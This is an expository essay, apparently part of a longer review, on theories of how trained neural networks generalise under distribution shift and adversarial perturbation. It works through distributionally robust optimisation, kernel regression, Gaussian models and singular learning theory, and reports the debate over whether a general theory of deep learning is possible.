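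Adversarial vulnerability can also carry over from pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that the vulnerability of networks pretrained without labels on ImageNet correlated strongly with that of linear classifiers built on their features for other tasks. Pretraining helps more with some shifts than with others. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.1% to 82.6% on datasets with artificially controlled shifts, but only from 52.6% to 67.8% on real-world datasets. The networks handled spurious correlations much worse than other shifts, even several others combined.

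### Worst cases over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation treats shifts and attacks as one problem. The engineer chooses a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions that the network might meet and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

Several familiar methods differ only in the choice of $\mathcal U$:

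- If $\mathcal U$ contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training.
- If $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution that results from moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$, this is adversarial training. The worst such distribution moves every input to the point where its loss is highest.
- If $\mathcal U$ contains all mixtures of known groups, such as hospitals, the method minimises the loss on the worst group, because the average over a mixture cannot exceed the loss on its worst member.

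Taori and colleagues note that researchers have used the method to train networks that resist attacks and networks with higher accuracy on the group where they perform worst. They could not include any such network in their 2020 comparison because they knew of none already trained on ImageNet.

The error in use cannot exceed the worst-case error as long as the distribution met in use belongs to $\mathcal U$. Suppose a network errs on 2% of its original inputs, and $\mathcal U$ allows any re-weighting that makes no kind of input more than ten times as common. The error can then be at most 20%. The actual error may be lower, and the bound does not cover inputs that never occurred in the original data.

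In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier's worst-case accuracy depends heavily on $\mathcal U$. If $\mathcal U$ contains the original distribution and the one in which the weak features lose their connection with the label, the worst-case accuracy is 95% for the strong-feature classifier and 50% for the averaging classifier. If the strong feature loses its connection instead, the figures are 50% and 99.87%. If $\mathcal U$ contains all three distributions, both figures are 50%. The training data are the same in each case, so the engineer cannot use them to choose $\mathcal U$.

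Choosing a very large $\mathcal U$ for safety does not help either. If $\mathcal U$ contains both a two-class distribution and the same distribution with every label reversed, no classifier can guarantee accuracy above 50% on both.

### Kernel regression on shifted data

For a single known test distribution, it is possible to calculate the expected error instead of a worst case. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the average-case theory of kernel regression in this way. The theory splits the target function into components $\phi_i$ that are uncorrelated and of equal size on the training distribution. After a shift, some components may become larger or smaller, and some may become correlated. The overlap matrix records these changes:

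$$O_{ij}=\mathbb E_{x\sim D'}\big[\phi_i(x)\,\phi_j(x)\big]$$

Without a shift, its diagonal entries are 1 and the others 0. In terms of the learnabilities $\ell_i$ and target coefficients $v_i$, the mean squared error relative to the noise-free target is

$$\mathcal E_{D'}=\sum_{i,j}O_{ij}(1-\ell_i)v_i(1-\ell_j)v_j+\frac{\sum_iO_{ii}\ell_i^2}{n-\sum_i\ell_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-\ell_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\Big)$$

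The first term is the part of the target that the method fails to learn, measured on the new data. The second term comes from random differences between training sets.

A distribution shift can raise or lower the error. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 9 and 1 and a single training example, the learnabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the error is 0.17 if the target is the first component. If the second component becomes twice as large on the new data, so that $O_{22}=4$, the error rises to 0.20 because the learned function contains a little of that component, although the target contains none. If the first component's mean square halves instead, the error falls to 0.09.

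Canatar and colleagues used the formula to search for the best and worst test distributions over 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines by changing how often each image occurs. The predicted errors agreed closely with those of kernel regression and of trained networks with 2,000 units per layer. The search for the worst distribution is a small case of distributionally robust optimisation. Its result depends on how far the search may go, because the distribution concentrated more on a single image the longer the search ran.

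The formula also shows that more data cannot remove some errors. Suppose the target is a linear function that depends equally on 60 directions, but the training inputs vary in only 40 of them. If the new inputs vary equally in all 60, the error stays at or above a third of the error from predicting zero everywhere, however much training data is added. The same problem arises with the photographs that have a red corner pixel.

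The formula requires the exact test distribution and, as in the original theory, the target's coefficients. It also assumes that the target function stays the same, which excludes shifts that change the relation between input and label. Canatar and colleagues note that their derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full proof, and that the theory describes neural networks only in the kernel regime, where features do not change. They suggest extending the theory to sets of test distributions but do not calculate the error under perturbations chosen to fool the trained network.

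### Adversarial training on Gaussian data

Theorists have used even simpler models to study adversarial training combined with a distribution shift. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study inputs with two normally distributed features, a core feature that always goes with the label and a spurious feature that goes with it in only some of the training examples. Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change at every step, so Wang, Pan and Wang train a linear classifier on the original data, use it to push each training input away from its label, and train a second classifier on the result.

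In the simplest case, the spurious feature always matches the label in training. Let the core feature have mean $2y$ and the spurious one mean $y$, each with standard deviation 1. The best linear classifier weights them in proportion to their means, 2 to 1. Pushing each feature by 0.5 against the label reduces the means to $1.5y$ and $0.5y$, so the best classifier for the perturbed data weights them 3 to 1 and relies less on the spurious feature. On new data where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, this raises accuracy from 91.0% to 94.3%.

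If the spurious feature has mean $2y$ and the core feature mean $y$, the same push has the opposite effect. The ratio of the spurious feature's weight to the core feature's weight rises from 2 to 3, and accuracy on the new data falls from 9.0% to 5.7%. The effect also depends on the kind of perturbation. If the limit applies to the perturbation's total length instead of to each feature, both means shrink by the same proportion, and in this example the classifier does not change.

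Wang, Pan and Wang find that whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features depends on the data. Earlier researchers had described a simple trade-off in which it does. Limited changes to each feature improved accuracy after the shift for a wide range of feature strengths when the spurious correlation was moderate, but when it was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn. Ordinary adversarial training gave the same pattern on simulated data.

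In this model, an adversarial perturbation lowers every feature's mean by the same amount, so weak features lose proportionally more. Adversarial training should then help when a shift disrupts weak features and hurt when it disrupts strong ones. This could explain why adversarial training helped Taori and colleagues' networks on paintings and sculptures but not on ImageNet-V2. Testing this explanation would require measuring the strength of the features that each shift changes.

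With Gaussian data in many dimensions, a single calculation gives all three errors. Take the task of Schmidt and colleagues (mean $y\theta$, standard deviation $\sigma$) and a classifier whose weights $w$ are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The errors are

$$\Phi\Big(\!-\frac{w^\top\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\Big),\qquad \Phi\Big(\!-\frac{w^\top\theta'}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\Big),\qquad \Phi\Big(\!-\frac{w^\top\theta-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\Big)$$

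for new data from the same distribution, for shifted data with mean $y\theta'$, and for an attack that moves each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In 10,000 dimensions, these sums differ by only a few percent from one training set to the next. The table assumes that every coordinate of $\theta$ is $1$ or $-1$, that $\sigma=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and that 30% of the coordinates lose their connection with the label in the shift.

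| Training examples | In-distribution error | Error after the shift | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.8% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

With 20 training examples, the attack does more damage than the shift, and with 200 it does less. An attacker can exploit every weight, including the part that is only noise from the training sample. More data average out that noise but cannot restore the connections that the shift breaks. The calculation is a small joint theory, but it requires the mean and spread of every coordinate and a list of the connections that the shift will break, and nobody has either for photographs.

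### Seven facts and six theories

The table compares six candidate theories with seven facts about trained networks. "Predicts" means that someone derived the fact, or a new instance of it, from the theory, and an experiment confirmed it. "Accommodates" means that the theory can explain the fact once it is known.

| Fact | Simplicity bounds | Kernel theory | Gaussian linear models | Sparsity theorem | Non-robust features | Superposition |
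|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks fit random labels, yet generalise on real data | accommodates | predicts | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Scaling exponents | accommodates | accommodates | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| The accuracy line and its breaks | silent | silent | predicts | silent | silent | silent |
| Equal test accuracy, unequal accuracy after a shift | silent | accommodates | accommodates | accommodates | silent | silent |
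| Adversarial examples transfer between networks | silent | silent | accommodates | silent | accommodates | accommodates |
| Networks learn from perturbed images alone | silent | silent | accommodates | silent | predicts | accommodates |
| Robustness to one kind of perturbation but not another | silent | silent | accommodates | silent | accommodates | silent |

Wilson would probably object to the first cell, but his bound gives a low error for real data only after someone has trained the network and found that it compresses well. Kernel theory predicts the error in advance for a method that fits every label exactly, and experiments on images confirmed the predictions. The theory applies to trained networks only while their features hardly change.

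Kernel theory derives a power law in the error from a power law in the data, but it has not predicted the scaling exponents of language models. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the data exponent for two small text collections. The table has no column for their theory because it concerns the statistics of text and does not address the other six facts.

The Gaussian model can be said to predict the accuracy line because it correctly implied which kind of noise would preserve it. The model also implies that attacks should break the line. However, it doesn't give the slope in advance or identify which networks will rise above the line. *Models Out of Line* (2022) describes such networks as extremely rare and says it is unclear which of their properties place them above it.

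Three theories allow networks with equal test accuracy to perform differently after a shift, but none gives the size of the difference. In kernel theory, two kernels can have the same error on the original data and different errors on the new data. But the formula has no term for the random seed, which was the only thing D'Amour and colleagues changed. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which a sparse classifier must keep its accuracy, but a classifier that violates the condition may still do well. A full explanation would also have to account for the strength of the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one network's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger.

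The experiment with perturbed images supports the theory of non-robust features most directly, because Ilyas and colleagues designed it to test that theory. Gaussian linear models can also reproduce the result. If the target labels are random and the perturbation follows the signs of the first classifier's weights, the original images' contributions cancel on average and the second classifier learns those signs. This supports the theory of non-robust features more than it provides an alternative, because the weights in such a model correspond to faint but useful features. Superposition requires one extra assumption to explain this experiment and another to explain transfer.

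The table has no column for perceptual manifolds because the theory addresses none of the seven facts, although Salvatore and colleagues confirmed its predictions about robust accuracy. A set that fills almost the whole space of images would be close to every image in any network, but this closeness does not explain why a perturbation made for one network also fools another.

The last row uses "accommodates" for non-robust features because the theory would be equally compatible with a network whose robust features survived both small pixel changes and blur, and one whose robust features survived only the pixel changes. Both are possible because the definition of a robust feature depends on which perturbations are allowed. To predict which protections carry over, a joint theory would need to list the features a network uses and give the effect of each kind of attack and shift on every one.

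## Whether a general theory should be expected

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will find a general theory of trained networks. Simon and colleagues make the most detailed case for one. They call it learning mechanics, after the mechanics of physics, and want it to describe how networks change during training in terms of averages over many weights and examples. They hope it will give quantitative predictions from first principles and eventually produce results that are useful throughout machine learning.

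### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues draw their evidence from five bodies of work:

- simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinite width, in which large networks become simpler
- empirical laws that relate measurable averages, such as scaling laws
- theories of training settings, such as the learning rate
- behaviour that very different networks have in common

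Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, are among the solvable cases. Suppose that two weights in successive layers start at the same small value, and that their product $u$ has to reach a target strength $s$. With the loss $\frac12(s-u)^2$ and very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at $s$. Starting from 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches half its target at time 1.04, and one of strength 1 at time 3.45. The network therefore learns the strongest parts of a task first. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complex ones.

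One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss. In a direction with curvature $c$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\gamma c$. If $c$ is above $2/\gamma$, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers use the whole training set for every step, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\gamma$ and then stays there. Theorists have since derived equations that closely match the path of the weights in this regime, but how curvature affects generalisation is still an open problem.

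The most useful result is a rule for choosing the learning rate. With standard scaling of the weights, the best learning rate falls as networks become wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. A different scaling, which keeps wide networks in the rich regime, also keeps the best rate nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Researchers have also found similar internal representations in many separately trained networks, although the degree of similarity depends on the measure.

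### Averages and worst cases

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade. None of the ten mentions distribution shift or adversarial perturbation. Telgarsky similarly excludes safety, length generalisation and interpretability from his list of open questions in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*.

A theory of averages could still predict some errors under distribution shift and adversarial perturbation. Canatar and colleagues' formula already gives an average error for a specified shift. Robust error is also an average over inputs, and theorists can calculate it exactly in the Gaussian model.

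One law that Simon and colleagues discuss even concerns sensitivity to the input. If $W_1$ is the table of first-layer weights and $f$ the network's output, trained networks approximately satisfy

$$W_1^{\top}W_1\ \propto\ \mathbb E_x\big[\nabla_xf(x)\,\nabla_xf(x)^{\top}\big]$$

The right-hand side describes how steeply the output changes, on average, in each direction of the input space. If the left-hand side is nine times as large in one direction as in another, the typical slope is about three times as steep in the first direction. The law is heuristic and gives only proportions, so it does not determine how large a perturbation must be to change an answer.

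Even the exact mean squared slope would not be enough to predict robust error. Consider two classifiers that output $1$ or $-1$ on natural inputs and are linear around each of them. The first has a slope of 1 at every input. The second has a slope of 10 at 1% of inputs and 0 at the rest, so the mean squared slope is 1 for both. Perturbations of length 0.5 can change none of the first classifier's answers and 1% of the second's. At length 1.5, they can change all of the first classifier's answers but still only 1% of the second's. A theory of robust error would need the whole distribution of slopes and, for a real network, a description of how the slope changes away from the original input.

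### Explaining facts after the event

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts experimenters already knew. The main exception is the learning-rate rule, which engineers could also find by experiment or derive from a simple model. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that the academic theory had not helped them with language models. Learning mechanics also does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network.

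Simon and colleagues anticipated several of these objections and reply that theories of small parts of a system can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. They answer those who point to decades of failure by arguing that the success of deep learning is recent and that most sciences took decades to develop. Earlier theorists also had a different aim. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) describes deep learning theory in 2016 as the extension of statistical learning theory to obtain bounds that would explain how networks generalise.

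A few days later, the reviewer partly withdrew the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had seen the learning-rate rule as the achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but it built on earlier studies of how signals pass through wide random networks. The reviewer now credits this tradition with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice, but still calls a theory that explains why overparameterised networks generalise, and which features they learn, "far from established".

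Theorists have calculated the errors of kernel regression and two scaling exponents for text without fitting them to the results, so it is too strong to say that theory only explains things afterwards. But for networks that learn features, the successful predictions concern learning rates, the course of training and average loss, not the error under distribution shift or adversarial attack.

### A theory of data

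A commenter on the review suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the important complexity may lie in the data. The commenter compared this with statistical physics, where almost any collection of molecules behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on the details of that piece. A theory of data should also explain which tasks are alike. Writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

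The reviewer gave three replies:

1. The experiment with random labels had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation must take the data into account, so the later failures add little.
2. Simple models have been more productive than sophisticated ones. Studies of superposition in small networks led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading laboratory uses in production.
3. The failure of a theory of learning would not show that a theory of data would succeed, or that any adequate explanation exists.

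The reviewer added that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner generalises only if its inductive bias suits the data, so data alone cannot explain generalisation. Simon and colleagues likewise say that both theories are necessary.

For images, parts of a theory of data already exist. Batterman and Woodward describe photographs of woodland in which Ruderman and Bialek measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency $k$, meaning how rapidly it rises and falls across the picture. The result followed a power law:

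$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}$$

If $\eta$ is small, doubling the frequency reduces $S$ to about a quarter. Coarse and fine patterns then contribute about equally to the contrast, and the statistics look the same at every magnification. Batterman and Woodward attribute this to smooth surfaces interrupted by sharp edges at all scales.

Such a formula describes images in general, not what is in them. Batterman and Woodward argue that telling cats from dogs depends on correlations among three or more pixels, and that networks learn these. They accept that the correlations may be too complicated to translate into concepts people would recognise. An engineer might therefore have a theory of data that explains why networks can classify photographs and still not know which features a particular network uses.

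### The geometry of the loss

Researchers in singular learning theory look for the explanation in the shape of the loss around its minima. AXRP's *31* (2024), an interview with Daniel Murfet, describes the theory as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep networks. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings and shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data. Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) explains that theorists study this idealised process because gradient descent is hard to analyse, then test whether the results hold for ordinary networks.

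The central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\epsilon$ becomes small:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

For the loss $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, these settings form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. In the network with one hidden unit and loss $\frac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, the minima lie on a curve. The settings with low loss form a strip around this curve, with width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. The coefficient is the same at the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, although the sharpness differed by a factor of fifty.

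In a network with $d$ weights, an ordinary isolated minimum has $\lambda=d/2$. After $n$ training examples, the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about $\lambda/n$. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, an isolated minimum would give an excess of 10, far above the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes. If the network's many equivalent weight settings reduce $\lambda$ to 500, the excess is 0.01.

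The theory also describes how a Bayesian learner chooses between regions of weights. It prefers the region with the lower free energy, approximately

$$F=nL+\lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is the lowest training loss in the region. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and $\lambda=5$, and another has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda=50$. The learner prefers the first until it has about 49,000 examples, then switches to the more accurate but more complex solution.

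In principle, this is also relevant to distribution shift. If two regions fit the training data equally well, the formula makes the one with the smaller $\lambda$ more probable by a factor of $n$ raised to the difference between the coefficients. For 50,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are 50,000 to 1. A theorist who knew the coefficients could predict which of two rules a Bayesian learner would apply to photographs with a yellow corner pixel, though not which rule was correct. Hoogland looks to a trained network's internal structure to tell such rules apart.

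The formula leaves out the constant $c$, which could matter a great deal in large networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the approximation errors may grow exponentially with the number of weights when data are limited. With a million weights, $\lambda=500$ and 50,000 examples, the term $\lambda\ln n$ is about 5,400. If $c$ differs between two regions by a factor of 1.01 for each weight, their free energies differ by another 10,000, enough to reverse the preference. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a defender replied that physicists often use such approximations successfully and that only experiments can show when they work.

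*My criticism of singular learning theory* argues that the theory explains little about inductive bias at a fine-grained level. Murfet has conceded that it gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, and that its specific results on generalisation cover only a few simple types of network. The theory does show that a model with a huge number of weights need not overfit. Predicting the error of a realistic network would also require calculating or measuring its $\lambda$ and showing that gradient descent behaves enough like Bayesian learning.

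### Reading the algorithm inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability might let researchers predict a network's failures without a general law. They try to work out which features a trained network represents and how it combines them. If an engineer discovered that her cat and dog classifier reverses its answer when the top-left pixel is yellow, she could predict that it would fail on every photograph where that pixel is yellow, without knowing why training had produced this rule.

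Researchers have found many recognisable mechanisms in large networks, and the experiments on predicting a language model's individual answers from its internal state show that such knowledge can help after a mild shift. But Simon and colleagues describe this research as mostly qualitative, with no agreed definition of a mechanistic description. Much of it assumes that features correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, that they occupy identifiable parts of the network, that only a few matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will establish when these assumptions hold.

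An explanation that accurately predicts a network's answers on natural inputs can fail to predict its answers under attack. Suppose a classifier's score is a strong feature, equal to $1$ or $-1$, plus 0.001 times the sum of 10,000 weak features. The weak features are independent noise with standard deviation 1, so their total contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1. Describing the classifier as using the strong feature alone predicts nearly every answer correctly. But an attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.15 can change the score by 1.5 and reverse nearly every answer. To predict robust error, a description of the network must include the many small influences that an explanation for human readers would normally leave out.

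### Data with no short description

The most serious argument that a general theory is impossible starts from the complexity of natural data:

1. A network's errors depend on the structure of its training data and of the data it meets in use.
2. That structure has no short description. Simon and colleagues themselves remark that people invented deep learning because nobody can write down a function that tells cats from dogs.
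3. A theory has to be short enough for people to state and use.

Even if the second premise is true, the argument shows only that no theory can predict a network's errors in detail. Nobody can prove that premise in general, because a shorter description might always turn up. If a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 test images, specifying which ones takes about 2,860 bits, but specifying how many takes only 14. A short theory might therefore predict the number of errors even if none could list the images.

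Physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without describing the position of every molecule, because the pressure depends on a few averages. Similarly, Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the data exponent for natural text from two measured numbers, without a short description of English. A theory can also take long lists of measurements as input, as kernel theory does with eigenvalues and coefficients.

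The argument against expecting a general theory is stronger for errors that depend on details of the data or the network. Whether a skin-cancer network fails on unmarked lesions depends on whether the doctors who supplied its training images tended to mark suspicious ones, which no general statistic of photographs would reveal. In this respect, adversarial vulnerability may be more like the fracture of metal than the pressure of a gas. Engineers predict fracture by combining general laws of crack growth with an inspection of the particular piece. A theory of networks could likewise combine general laws with details from interpretability or direct tests, but it would then need measurements of each network.

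### Impossible and unfinished

Even with better mathematics, no theory can predict a network's error after a shift that nobody has specified. The impossibility theorems show that unlabelled inputs from the new setting are not enough to predict the error without further assumptions.

An unspecified shift can still be predictable if it resembles earlier ones. Suppose an engineer has tested a network at 20 hospitals and treats the next one as a random draw from the same population. The probability that the network's error will be higher there than at all the others is then at most 1 in 21. This bound relies on an assumption about hospitals rather than a theory of networks, and the assumption fails if the next hospital is unusual in some new way.

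No known theorem rules out calculating the slope of an accuracy line, the spread in accuracy between random seeds, or the average robust error of a network that learns features, provided the theorist can measure the data and specify the shift or attack. Nor does any theorem explain why theorists have so far failed to derive scaling exponents across realistic settings. It is reasonable to expect theories that predict these quantities, but the evidence does not show how soon they will arrive or whether one set of equations will cover every quantity.
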